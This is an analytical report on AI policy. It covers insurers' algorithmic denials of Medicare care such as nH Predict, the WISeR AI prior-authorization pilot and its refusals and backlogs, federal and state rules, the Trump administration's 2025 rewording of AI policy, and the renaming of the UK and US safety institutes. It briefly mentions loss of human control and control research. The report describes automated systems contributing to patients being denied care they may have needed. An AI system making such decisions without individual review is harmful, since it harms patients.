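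UnitedHealthcare's denial rate doubled while the company was automating its reviews. In early 2021 it tested a model for automatic authorization, and the minutes of an internal meeting recorded that cases were handled faster and more were denied. A presentation from January 2022 described a naviHealth coordinator using nH Predict "to determine optimal" placement for a patient still in hospital. That wording is hard to reconcile with naviHealth's description of the tool as only a guide.

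None of this proves that software caused the increase. The staff did not compare cases that went through nH Predict with similar cases that did not. According to the minutes, the extra denials came from evidence that the first reviewers had missed, which would make them corrections. The government had relaxed some admission rules during the pandemic, so 2020 may be an unusual starting point. But UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for skilled nursing facilities was nine times higher in 2022 than in 2019, before the pandemic, so a return to normal cannot explain the whole rise. The staff considered the figures troubling regardless of whether people or software had made the decisions.

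The concern continued after the change of administration. Following further reports by the health department's inspector general, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, wrote to all three insurers to demand records, according to *Blumenthal & Hawley Press Medicare Advantage Insurers About Refusal of Care*, published by Blumenthal's office.

### The federal rules and where they came from

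The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, adopted its main restriction in April 2023, more than six months before Harris's speech. The rule has applied to Medicare Advantage plans since January 2024. It lets insurers use prior authorization only to confirm a diagnosis or other medical criteria, or to check that care is medically necessary. They may apply their own internal criteria only where traditional Medicare's are not fully established. Federal inspectors had found that insurers refused care in 2019 on grounds outside Medicare's rules, according to a STAT article excerpted in the AI Incident Database. The rule matters for nH Predict because a predicted discharge date is not one of Medicare's criteria. If a patient still needs daily skilled care and meets the other conditions, an insurer cannot refuse to pay because similar patients went home sooner.

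*Denied by AI*, a page from the Goldsmith Awards for journalism, credits STAT's series with prompting new federal rules. The series cannot have prompted this rule, which CMS proposed in December 2022, three months before the first article.

CMS explicitly addressed algorithms in guidance to insurers in February 2024. It said insurers could use software to help predict a patient's length of stay, but could not end payment based on the prediction alone and first had to consider the individual patient's condition. CMS also warned that algorithms could worsen discrimination and told insurers to check their tools for bias. The warning resembled what Harris had said in London, but CMS was explaining its 2023 rule and existing anti-discrimination law.

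In May 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published a rule on discrimination under section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act of 2010. One section requires hospitals, insurers and others that receive federal health money to make reasonable efforts to find out whether their "patient care decision support tools" use factors such as race, sex, age or disability, and to reduce any resulting risk of discrimination. HHS had proposed the rule in August 2022, more than a year before the executive order. The rule would not help every patient, because software that cuts off everybody's care too early may be inaccurate without being discriminatory.

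| Measure | Date | Did it come from Executive Order 14110? | After January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage rule | April 2023 | No, from Medicare law | CMS kept its limits when it revised the programme's rules in April 2025 |
| CMS guidance on algorithms | February 2024 | No, it explained the 2023 rule | Insurers' duties under the 2023 rule continued |
| HHS plan on automated public benefits | April 2024 | Yes | Advice to states, with no binding force |
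| Anti-discrimination rule | May 2024 | No, from the Affordable Care Act | The section on tools took full effect on 1 May 2025 |
| Proposed Medicare Advantage rule on AI | November 2024 | No, from Medicare law, though it followed the order | CMS left it out of the final rule in April 2025 |
| HHS strategic plan on AI | January 2025 | Yes | A statement of strategy, with no binding force |

Trump's revocation of the order did not repeal the 2023 and 2024 rules, because each rested on a statute. Changing them would have required new rulemaking or a court decision. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the anti-discrimination rule, but those parts concerned gender identity.

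The clearest loss was a November 2024 proposal to require Medicare Advantage insurers to provide services equitably whether a person or an automated system made the decision. CMS declined to adopt it in April 2025 but left open the possibility of regulating AI later. The proposal would have added less than it appears to, because anti-discrimination law already applied to the insurers.

### Medicare's own AI pilot

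In June 2025 CMS announced the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model, a pilot that brings AI-assisted prior authorization into traditional Medicare, which had seldom required approval in advance. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the Medicare Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model* (2025) calls the pilot one of the largest expansions of prior authorization in the programme's history. *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden* (Yaver, 2026) points out that CMS announced it within days of celebrating a pledge by private insurers to use prior authorization less.

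WISeR began on 1 January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, and CMS plans to run it until the end of 2031. One technology company in each state reviews requests for selected services, such as steroid injections for back pain, nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for wounds. A doctor can ask for approval first, or treat the patient and face a review before Medicare pays. Emergency care is exempt.

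The software helps check whether a request meets Medicare's existing coverage rules. Unlike nH Predict, it does not predict when a patient should go home, so it avoids the problem with medians. CMS also requires a qualified clinician to make any recommendation against payment. Cost is also a real problem. Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care* cites KFF's finding that average spending on a skin substitute rose from about $2,300 in 2019 to $21,200 in 2024.

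Critics object most strongly to how CMS pays the companies. Medicare reimburses its usual contractors for the cost of their reviews, but it pays the WISeR companies a share of the money it saves. *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a decision by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, calls this a "novel payment approach". A company earns nothing from a case if the patient wins on appeal, but most people in Medicare Advantage did not appeal, and most WISeR patients may not either.

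*New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) describes about 1,000 pages that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, obtained by suing CMS. According to EFF, poor quality scores reduce a company's payment rate by only 5 to 10%. Two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and Virtix, the reviewer in Washington state, refused more requests than it approved. One request went unanswered for 83 days, although CMS expects a decision within 72 hours. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer, the company for Ohio, warned CMS that its software was incomplete and not fully tested. It planned to approve every request automatically until the software was ready.

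Between January and March, CMS wrote to four of the six companies about backlogs, missing letters and patterns of denials, according to Hanson's Newsweek article *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear*. Genzeon, in New Jersey, had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days. Hanson notes that CMS's letters do not establish whether anyone lost care they needed. EFF has collected complaints from doctors about patients in severe pain, but many of these concern delays, which a badly run review could also cause without AI.

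HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) summarises a study by Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett, who compared treatment in the six pilot states with the rest of the country before and after the launch. In the first six months, steroid injections fell by 15.0% relative to the earlier level, and the other services that needed approval fell by 19.5%. Services that did not need approval showed no significant change, according to TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash*. This makes it more likely that the pilot caused the fall. Neprash said the researchers could not yet tell "whether the care not received was wasteful or necessary". Some of the missing treatment may also have been delayed in the backlogs.

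Opposition has come from both parties. In June 2026 a committee of the Republican-led House voted to bar spending on the pilot (Olsen 2026, *House committee takes step toward blocking Medicare AI prior authorization pilot*). In July, however, Senate Republicans defeated a Democratic attempt to repeal it, by 50 votes to 46 (Olsen 2026, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*). Congress then passed a stopgap spending law that left WISeR running and expires on 11 December. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) expects another short extension and thinks the health spending bill may not appear before the new Congress, in which Democrats will control both chambers.

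### State laws on automated denials

Several states have passed laws that directly regulate insurers' software. California's law, in force since January 2025, requires a licensed doctor or other qualified professional to decide whether care is medically necessary. An insurer's AI tool must take account of the patient's own medical history and may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Texas, Arizona, Maryland and Nebraska followed in 2025 with their own limits. In Texas, a company that reviews claims may not use an automated system to make any part of a denial decision.

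These laws would not help the older man in Harris's speech if he had a Medicare Advantage plan. Federal law overrides most state regulation of those plans, which is also why the UnitedHealth plaintiffs lost some of their claims. Traditional Medicare is a federal programme, so state insurance law does not govern it either. Texas and Arizona restrict automated denials by the private insurers they regulate, but those restrictions do not apply to the AI-assisted review that CMS is testing on older residents of both states.

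State laws also don't specify how carefully a doctor must review a case before signing a denial, so a doctor who approves the software's recommendation in a minute may still comply.

### How much depended on the full-spectrum framing

Very little of a Medicare Advantage patient's legal protection came from the "full-spectrum" framing of AI risk. CMS would have had the same power to stop an insurer from relying on a predicted discharge date even if Harris had never spoken and Biden had never signed the order. The administration may have written its guidance more readily because its leaders were talking about harmful algorithms, but the guidance explained a rule that was already in place.

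The framing mattered more for the government's own use of AI, including WISeR. M-24-10, the budget office's memo under Biden's order, also covered systems that contractors ran for agencies, so its rules for rights-impacting AI would almost certainly have applied to WISeR. CMS would have had to test the system in realistic conditions before using it, unless the agency's chief AI officer granted a waiver.

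The budget office replaced that memo in April 2025. The new version included some similar safeguards for "high-impact" AI but gave agencies a year to adopt them. CMS launched WISeR three months before that deadline. In Ohio, the program launched with software that its supplier had not finished testing.

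## How the US government removed the framing in 2025

The budget office replaced M-24-10 as part of a series of changes that began on 20 January 2025, Trump's first day back in office, and continued until December. Trump and his officials revoked Biden's order, rewrote documents that agencies had produced under it, and set new conditions for companies that sell AI to the government. Revoking the order removed the main legal duty that Biden had placed on AI developers. Most of the later steps changed the wording of official documents, and so changed what federal staff and their partners were supposed to look for.

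### The revocation of Executive Order 14110

Trump revoked Biden's AI order within hours of taking office, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. The White House's Executive Order 14148, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), lists the AI order as item (ggg) among 78 cancelled Biden orders and memoranda. It also cancelled an order that ended vaccination requirements for federal workers and one on sanctions in the West Bank.

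Trump justified the whole list in two paragraphs. He complained about diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), open borders and "climate extremism", but gave no reason specific to AI, so the text doesn't show whether he objected to Biden's instructions on discrimination, the reporting duty for powerful models, or both.

Both were removed at the same time. The Commerce Department was no longer instructed to make developers report on models above the computing thresholds. Guidance agencies had already published, including M-24-10, stayed in place for the time being. Trump told the directors of two White House policy councils to review everything the government had done under the 78 documents and to rescind, replace or amend it as appropriate.

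His list also included Executive Order 14091, Biden's 2023 order on racial equity. Friedler and Selbst (2025) point out in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* that the budget office took M-24-10's definition of algorithmic discrimination from that order. Agencies had to follow the memo for another ten weeks, even though its main term for bias was defined by a revoked order.

In March, Trump told Congress that the national emergency over cyberattacks declared in 2015 "remains in effect". Biden had used his AI order to amend the 2015 order that declared it. Trump had cancelled Biden's plan to make cloud companies report foreigners who trained large models on their machines, but a president could still use the emergency powers behind that plan.

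### Executive Order 14179 and the review of Biden's policies

On 23 January Trump signed Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", which takes up little more than a page in the Federal Register (2025). Biden's order had been about "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI. Trump wrote that the United States must develop systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas", without defining ideological bias. He made it national policy to strengthen American dominance in AI for the sake of "human flourishing, economic competitiveness, and national security". He mentioned safety only in citing the title of Biden's order, and did not mention discrimination.

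The order set up a review of Biden's policies in four steps:

1. Three White House officials, responsible for science, AI and national security, review every action that agencies took under Executive Order 14110.
2. With the agencies, they identify actions that conflict with the new policy or might obstruct it.
3. The heads of the agencies suspend, revise or rescind those actions, or propose to do so, as far as the law allows.
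4. If a change takes time, they grant every exemption that the existing rules permit until it is final.

The fourth step mattered because repealing a formal regulation can take months, while an agency can often grant an exemption quickly. The test in the second step did not distinguish between kinds of risk, so requirements to check for bias and for weapons knowledge could both count as obstacles to dominance. Officials could defend the weapons requirement more easily because national security was one of the policy's three goals.

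The review was also legally limited to what agencies had done under Biden's order, so it did not cover the Medicare Advantage rule of April 2023.

Trump also gave the budget office 60 days to revise M-24-10 and M-24-18, its companion memo on buying AI, and gave the White House 180 days to write an action plan. The revised memos came out ten days late, on 3 April, and the plan one day late, on 23 July.

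### Vice President Vance in Paris

Vice President JD Vance presented the new policy on 11 February at the AI Action Summit in Paris, the third summit in the series that began at Bletchley Park. He said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not "AI safety". Harris had called the choice between protecting the public and advancing innovation a false one, but Vance presented safety and opportunity largely as competing goals. "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," he said, according to the transcript in The Spectator's *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*.

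The law firm Mintz summarises his four priorities in *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025):

- to make American AI the world's gold standard
- to avoid excessive regulation
- to remove ideological bias from AI
- to chart a "pro-worker growth path" for AI

The last of these overlaps with the present harms on Harris's list, because she and Biden had also promised to protect workers. The list of priorities no longer included discrimination, and the only kind of bias left on it was ideological.

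Vance said his approach did not mean that all concerns about safety "go out the window". *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (Hodges, 2025) quotes this remark with approval and interprets the speech as a call to replace an overemphasis on safety with a focus on opportunity, which seems a fair reading. Vance still left room for work on some risks, and the administration later used it to address weapons and cyberattacks.

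More than 60 countries signed a joint statement at the summit, pledging among other things to make AI more accessible, but the United States did not (Associated Press, 2025). Britain did not sign either (Fortune, 2025). A British government spokesperson said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not address national security enough. Fifteen months earlier, both countries had signed the Bletchley Declaration, which covered fairness as well as catastrophe.

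The speech and the refusals had no legal effect, since the Paris statement was not binding, but they mattered diplomatically. In 2023 Harris had offered her definition of AI safety to other governments as a model, and now the United States would not join them in a general declaration. Within days the British government renamed its institute.

### Two meanings of "bias"

In early March, NIST sent a revised cooperative research and development agreement to the companies, universities and other organisations in the US institute's consortium, according to Biometric Update. These agreements are contracts between a federal laboratory and its partners. Genevieve Smith (2025), citing a report in Wired, writes that NIST had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members and had asked them to prioritise "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing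 and economic competitiveness". Nearly all of that phrase comes from Trump's order of 23 January.

Biometric Update says NIST told scientists to remove every reference to the three terms from their objectives. Smith describes a narrower change, in which the terms were deleted from a list of skills. Smith's version is more specific and probably closer to the agreement's text. In either case, the agreement bound only those who signed it, and only in their joint work with NIST, so a university could still study discrimination with other money.

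The previous agreement had encouraged members to look for bias and discrimination in models' outputs, so NIST replaced one meaning of "bias" with another:

- **Bias as unequal treatment** means that a system makes worse decisions or more errors for some groups of people than for others.
- **Ideological bias** means that a system's answers have a political slant.

Suppose a chatbot advises job seekers. If it steers women towards lower-paid jobs than equally qualified men, it is biased in the first sense, even if it never mentions politics. If it tells every user that the minimum wage is a good policy, it is biased in the second sense, even though it treats everyone alike.

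The two faults also need different tests. To find the first, researchers can give the chatbot pairs of applicants who differ only in sex and compare the advice, much as the British institute had done with teenagers from richer and poorer families. To find the second, they have to decide what a neutral answer about the minimum wage would be. They can ask the same question from a left-wing and a right-wing point of view and check whether the chatbot is equally helpful, but they still need a standard of neutrality that people with different politics can agree on.

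Smith argues that bias in the first sense is a technical fault that scientists can measure, not a matter of ideology. She calls the change short-sighted. Her argument is strong for cases such as face recognition, where a match is either right or wrong. It is weaker where people disagree about what equal treatment requires, such as whether a lender should approve the same share of applicants from each group or apply the same cut-off to everybody. Scientists can measure the difference, but their measurements can't settle which rule the lender should use.

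The two meanings of "bias" can also conflict. A developer that trains the chatbot to stop steering women into lower-paid work reduces unequal treatment, but a critic could call the same training an engineered social agenda. An official trying to reduce both kinds of bias would need a rule for such cases, and neither Trump's January order nor the reported wording of NIST's agreement contains one.

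NIST's own staff had to work with the new instructions too. Whitford (2025), in *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics*, wrote in April that the directive had begun to reach government scientists. She saw a tension with the agency's reputation as an apolitical champion of scientific integrity. The older meaning partly survived in its work. When NIST renamed and reorganised the consortium in 2026, one of the task groups was "Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations", according to ANSI (2026). Existing members had to sign another amendment to stay in the consortium, according to NIST.

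### The budget office's "high-impact AI"

On 3 April 2025 the budget office replaced both of Biden's AI memos. M-25-21 replaced the memo on agencies' own use of AI, and AGORA, a database of AI policies, has an unofficial copy of the new text (*Memo 25-21*, 2025). In M-25-22, the new memo on buying AI, the office told agencies to acquire "effective and trustworthy AI capabilities in a timely and cost-effective manner", according to MeriTalk.

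Biden's budget office had sorted AI uses into "safety-impacting" and "rights-impacting" and set some extra requirements for the second. Trump's officials merged the two into "high-impact AI", meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects rights or safety. The table shows the main changes, most of which Friedler and Selbst identify.

| Subject | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
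|---|---|---|
| Categories | "Safety-impacting" and "rights-impacting" | "High-impact" |
| Housing, credit, jobs and similar | "Equal opportunities, including equitable access" | "Access" |
| Damage to the climate and environment | Part of the definition of safety-impacting AI | Not in the definition |
| Voting systems and many kinds of school software | Presumed to need safeguards | No longer on the list |
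| Telling people about decisions that harm them | Required | Dropped |
| Letting people opt out of AI-enabled decisions | Required | Dropped |
| Discrimination | Separate duty to monitor and reduce it | Part of general monitoring for effects that may be illegal |
| Tests and impact assessments before use | Required | Required |
| Human review and appeal | Required where practicable | Required "when appropriate" |
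| Deadline for meeting the rules or stopping use | 1 December 2024 | 3 April 2026 |

Friedler and Selbst find the continuity between the two memos more striking than the changes. The definition of AI is the same and can still cover even the simplest systems. Agencies must still stop using a system if they do not follow the minimum practices, and each must still have a chief AI officer and publish an inventory of its AI uses. Friedler helped write the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and contributed to M-24-10, so she has some interest in showing that the work lasted. But the texts support her, and Brookings also read the memos as a sign of continuity.

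The reasons for some of the cuts are less clear. M-24-10 has about 14,700 words and M-25-21 about 9,700, and Friedler and Selbst think brevity was one of the aims. For example, once there was only one category, the separate duty to monitor for discrimination could look redundant beside the general duty to monitor. They conclude that the cuts were also a change of policy, given the administration's wider hostility to such concerns. That is a reasonable inference for words like "equitable", whose removal saves almost no space.

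For an individual, the loss of notice would probably matter most. If a federal agency uses software to cut off a man's benefits, he should be able to have a person review the decision under either memo. M-24-10 also required the agency to notify people whom its AI had harmed. M-25-21 does not, so he may never learn that a faulty algorithm was involved.

The officials who issued the new memos described them as a way to speed things up. Lynne Parker of the White House science office said they would "remove unnecessary bureaucratic restrictions" (White House, 2025). An accompanying fact sheet, quoted by MeriTalk, recast chief AI officers as "change agents and AI advocates". These officers were still responsible for checking compliance, as they had been under Biden, so the same person now had to promote AI and decide when to waive the safeguards. A critic quoted by FedScoop questioned how faithfully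 agencies would apply the guidance.

Trump's officials could not have removed discrimination from the memo completely, because the AI in Government Act of 2020 required the budget office to issue guidance that would reduce bias in the government's use of AI. They cited the act when they told agencies to "mitigate any unlawful discrimination", and they listed fairness and outputs that "discriminate on the basis of a protected characteristic" among the risks to consider. The word "bias" does not appear in the main text. The word "unlawful" narrows the duty, since software can treat groups unequally without breaking a law.

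Trump's budget office put threats to people's rights and threats to their safety under a single heading, as Harris had wanted. But it called the heading "high-impact" instead of "safety", and the heading covered only agencies' use of AI.

In principle, M-25-21 also applies to Medicare's WISeR pilot. It presumes that AI used for "the allocation of care in the context of public insurance" is high-impact. It exempts pilot programmes of "limited scale and duration" if the chief AI officer approves, but WISeR covers six states for six years, which is hard to describe as limited.

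### The AI Action Plan

The White House published its plan, *Winning the Race*, on 23 July 2025. It opens by claiming that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, a passage reprinted with expert comments in CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025). The law firm Akin counted more than 100 directives to agencies and reported that officials expected to carry them out within six to twelve months (*White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*, 2025). The plan had no legal force of its own, so it depended on agencies to act on it within existing law.

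Two passages dealt directly with the full-spectrum framing. In one, the White House recommended that the government contract only with developers who ensure that their systems are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). In the other, it told NIST to remove references to misinformation, DEI and climate change from its risk management framework.

The second instruction does not match the framework's text well. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the framework does not specifically mention misinformation or disinformation. The framework does advise organisations to prioritise diversity, equity and inclusion in their workforce. NIST's companion document on generative AI contains more of what the White House wanted to remove, including entries on information integrity and environmental impacts. The White House did not ask NIST to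 delete the framework's phrase "fair with harmful bias managed", so the older meaning of bias survived there, at least for the time being. Deletions would not change the law, because the framework is voluntary.

The White House kept, and in places strengthened, work on catastrophic AI risks. *America's AI Action Plan* includes the headings "Invest in AI Interpretability, Control, and Robustness Breakthroughs" and "Build an AI Evaluations Ecosystem". Interpretability research tries to understand how a model reaches its outputs, control research looks for ways to keep a system within limits set by people, and robustness is a system's ability to work reliably in unfamiliar or hostile conditions. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, considers the call to invest in this research central to the plan and sees many of the plan's provisions as part of a growing bipartisan consensus.

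The White House also assigned tests for national security risks to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US institute's name since June. The centre was to work with developers and other agencies to examine whether the most advanced models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. Two of the three criteria in Biden's definition of a dual-use foundation model had covered the same risks. For biosecurity, the White House recommended, much as Biden had, that institutions with federal research money use suppliers of synthetic genetic material that screen their customers.

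Biden's order had required developers above a threshold to report their test results, whereas the plan relied on voluntary cooperation with the centre. The government still addressed catastrophic risk, but it had therefore lost its main legal tool for getting information about it.

The plan went further on loss of human control than Harris's London speech and NIST's list of twelve risks, which had both left it out. But funding research on control falls far short of warning that people might lose it, and the White House did not describe AI as a threat to humanity's survival.

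The administration also continued to address some present harms. One heading, "Combat Synthetic Media in the Legal System", concerns deepfakes used as false evidence in court. In May, Trump had signed a law that made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. The woman in Harris's speech whose partner threatens her with deepfakes therefore had more protection under federal law in 2025 than when Harris spoke, although the administration no longer discussed her case as a matter of AI safety.

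### The order on "woke AI"

Trump signed three executive orders along with the plan. Two concerned data centres and exports of American AI. The third, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", required agencies to buy only large language models that prioritise accuracy, objectivity and ideological neutrality, according to Akin. This made avoiding "ideological bias" a condition of government contracts, giving the phrase more practical force than it had in the January order.

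According to Michigan Public (2025), Trump counted diversity, equity and inclusion, critical race theory and "transgenderism" as partisan bias, and called them "an existential threat to reliable AI". Like Harris, he used "existential" for something other than human extinction.

The examples all concern ideas associated with the American left. The general wording applies equally to a chatbot that favours conservative views, as a rule of ideological neutrality should. But a company trying to avoid losing a contract would learn from the examples to worry mainly about left-wing ideas.

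At the signing Trump promised that the government would deal only with AI that pursues "truth, fairness and strict impartiality". Four months earlier NIST had dropped "AI fairness" from its agreement with researchers. These are consistent if "fairness", like "bias", had changed its meaning from equal treatment of the people a system affects to equal treatment of political opinions.

EFF argued that the administration was also attacking measures that reduce racist and sexist output and even hate speech, a problem developers had been trying to solve for more than a decade. It said the order would pressure companies into adapting their models to the administration's ideology. The first complaint reflects the conflict between the two meanings of bias, since a developer that corrects a model for racial stereotypes now has to consider whether a contracting officer will regard the correction as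 a slant. Whether the second is right depends on how agencies apply the order, since a contract rule could also make a slanted model more neutral.

The order did not apply to the models that companies sell to everyone else. But a developer may not want to maintain a separate version for the government, so a rule about federal purchases can influence what the public gets. Biden had hoped to have the same indirect influence through M-24-10.

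### The order against state AI laws

State laws mattered more once the federal rules on discrimination were weakened, and the administration turned to them next. Republicans in Congress had proposed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, but dropped it after opposition, according to CSET. The White House tried a milder approach in the Action Plan, writing that federal AI money should not go to states with "burdensome AI regulations" but that the government should not interfere with "prudent laws", as quoted in IAPP's *White House unveils AI Action Plan*. It gave no test for telling burdensome regulations from prudent laws.

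On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an order called "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence". He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered onerous. He also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with such laws, and asked his advisers to draft a bill that would override those laws.

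Trump gave Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination as an example, arguing that it might force AI models to produce false results to avoid a "differential treatment or impact" on protected groups. On this view, a law against one kind of bias creates another, because developers have to distort a model's answers to make outcomes more equal.

Trump's argument has some merit if a law requires equal outcomes whatever the facts. If an insurer's software accurately predicts that one group will make more claims than another, the insurer can equalise prices only by ignoring the prediction. But many cases of algorithmic discrimination involve a system that is wrong about people, such as face recognition that matches a photograph to an innocent man. Correcting that error makes the output both fairer and more truthful.

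The order did not repeal any state law, which a president cannot do alone. Colorado's law and the state limits on automated insurance denials remained valid unless Congress or a court overrode them. But the order could discourage legislators from passing new laws, especially in states that depended on the broadband money.

### Terms that went and terms that stayed

The table lists the main changes of wording in 2025 and the documents in which officials made them.

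| Term or subject under Biden | What happened in 2025 | New wording, if any | Document |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI | Replaced as the aim of policy | "Human flourishing, economic competitiveness, and national security" | Executive Order 14179 |
| "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" | Dropped from the skills expected of research partners | "Reducing ideological bias" | NIST's revised agreement, March 2025 |
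| "Algorithmic discrimination" | Definition revoked, then term replaced | "Unlawful discrimination" | Executive Order 14148 and M-25-21 |
| "Safety-impacting" and "rights-impacting" | Merged | "High-impact AI" | M-25-21 |
| "Equitable access" | Shortened | "Access" | M-25-21 |
| Misinformation, DEI and climate change | Marked for deletion from NIST's framework | None | AI Action Plan |
| "Bias" as unequal treatment | Kept as a word, with a new meaning | "Ideological bias" | Executive Order 14179, NIST's agreement and the AI Action Plan |
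| Fairness as a risk in agencies' use of AI | Kept | None | M-25-21 |
| Duty to stop using AI that breaks the rules | Kept, with a later deadline | None | M-25-21 |
| Tests for help with weapons and cyberattacks | Kept, but with no duty on developers to report | "National security risks" | AI Action Plan |
| Research on interpretability and control | Kept | None | AI Action Plan |

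## The renaming of the UK and US safety institutes

Britain took "safety" out of its AI institute's name on 14 February 2025, and Howard Lutnick, Trump's Commerce Secretary, did the same with the US institute on 3 June. Seven weeks later, the White House published the Action Plan, which told the renamed US centre to run tests for national security risks. Both governments kept the tests of whether AI could help with weapons and cyberattacks. The British minister ruled out a focus on bias, while Lutnick left it off his list without comment.

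### Peter Kyle's speech in Munich

Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government that replaced Sunak's in 2024, announced the AI Security Institute at the Munich Security Conference, three days after Vance spoke in Paris. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he began with economic growth and rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists". He argued that businesses would use AI only if they trusted it, so the government had to reduce AI's risks. He gave examples of state-sponsored hackers who used AI to write malicious code, people who used it to help plan violence, and fraudsters who impersonated bank officials on a live video call and stole $25 million.

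Kyle called these "real, tangible harms, happening right now". Ethics campaigners had made the same point in 2023 about wrongful arrests and unfair loan decisions, but the harms Kyle named were all deliberate attacks.

He said the new name matched what most people would expect such an institute to do. He also said its staff were not looking into freedom of speech and were "not deciding what counts as bias or discrimination", because they were scientists and not politicians. His reason is partly good, because tests cannot settle what equal treatment requires. But the institute's staff had measured differences in a model's career advice without settling that. Kyle's argument therefore supports leaving the definition of unfair bias to ministers, but not ending scientists' measurements.

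It is less clear why he mentioned freedom of speech, which was not one of the institute's four original testing areas. The closest was large disinformation campaigns.

Kyle and his officials described the exclusion of bias in three ways. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, announced that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". In Munich, Kyle said that the institute's scientists did not decide what counted as bias. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) used the mildest wording in *AI Security Institute*, a written statement to Parliament, which said that the scientists' work "doesn't centre on" these subjects. That wording would allow an occasional study of biased advice, but the press release gave the institute's staff little reason to propose one.

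Kyle's speech kept loss of control among the institute's subjects. He said that losing control of advanced AI, especially artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people across most intellectual tasks), "would be catastrophic" and "must be avoided at all costs". The press release did not mention this risk, which may be why *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (Meyer, 2025), a Fortune article that first appeared the evening before the speech, wrongly reported that the institute no longer seemed to be working on AI "running amok".

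### The crime team, foreign models and Anthropic

Kyle also gave the institute a new criminal misuse team, which would study crime and security problems with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing. One of its subjects was AI-made images of child sexual abuse, which the government was already trying to curb by making it illegal to own AI tools optimised to produce them. Kyle said the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds such material online, had seen reports of AI-generated images quadruple in a year. The institute therefore kept some work on present harms, since this work concerns harm to individuals and is close to Harris's example of deepfake abuse.

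Kyle told the institute to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed". He had mentioned DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose model had surprised the industry a few weeks earlier, and praised US companies for taking security seriously. The government would share the results with allies but could not discuss them publicly. It would also use the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory's military expertise to assess what advanced models could do in sciences with civilian and military uses. Kyle added that the tests were "not a barrier to market access", which had been true from the start.

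On the same day, the government announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore how AI, including the company's assistant Claude, could improve public services and help scientists. A separate unit for "sovereign AI" arranged the agreement. According to Meyer, the agreement was not exclusive, and the announcement gave no financial terms. Still, the government now hoped to gain economically from a company whose models its institute tested.

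Khlaaf (2025), AI Now's chief AI scientist, warned about this kind of relationship, though without naming Anthropic. Her *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* argued that the institute's defence partnership pointed towards the use of commercial AI models in national security. Such models can be vulnerable to cyberattack, and an adversary might extract sensitive data from them. She feared that superficial checks "under the banner of security" would clear them too early, and wanted evaluations "insulated from industry partnerships". Nothing in the announcement shows that the Anthropic agreement influenced any test. But the institute depended on companies for access to unreleased models, so it was reasonable to ask how the government would keep the agreement separate from the testing.

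### "The work won't change"

Kyle said the institute's work "won't change". Its chair, Ian Hogarth, said in the press release that its "focus from the start has been on security", and Kyle told Parliament that the new name reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on".

Hogarth's claim does not fit the institute's founding paper, in which the UK government stated that "both AI safety and security are in scope". Officials planned tests for bias, suggested that staff might also develop techniques to analyse training data for it, and expected the list of subjects to grow. Meyer also points out that the institute had invited grant applications on whether AI might manipulate public opinion or reinforce social biases in transport and emergency services.

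The claim is closer to the truth as an account of the tests themselves, because discrimination had disappeared from the institute's descriptions of its work by May 2024, nine months before Kyle's speech made the change official. The institute had already moved away from the subject without announcing it, which is the only way to reconcile Kyle's promise that the work would not change with his department's statement that it would not focus on bias.

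### The Ada Lovelace Institute's objection

The most detailed criticism came from Michael Birtwistle, an associate director at the Ada Lovelace Institute, the research body that had objected to the term "frontier model" in 2023. Mark Say, in *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*, prints a long extract. Birtwistle accepted that a government must deal with threats to national security and called fast action on criminal misuse "laudable". His concern was that officials had "explicitly cut out" any attention to bias. He argued that:

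- the International AI Safety Report, the review of evidence led by Yoshua Bengio, treats harms from bias, discrimination and lost privacy as well established
- the previous government had promised to address such harms through the institute
- it was now unclear whether anybody else had a plan to address them

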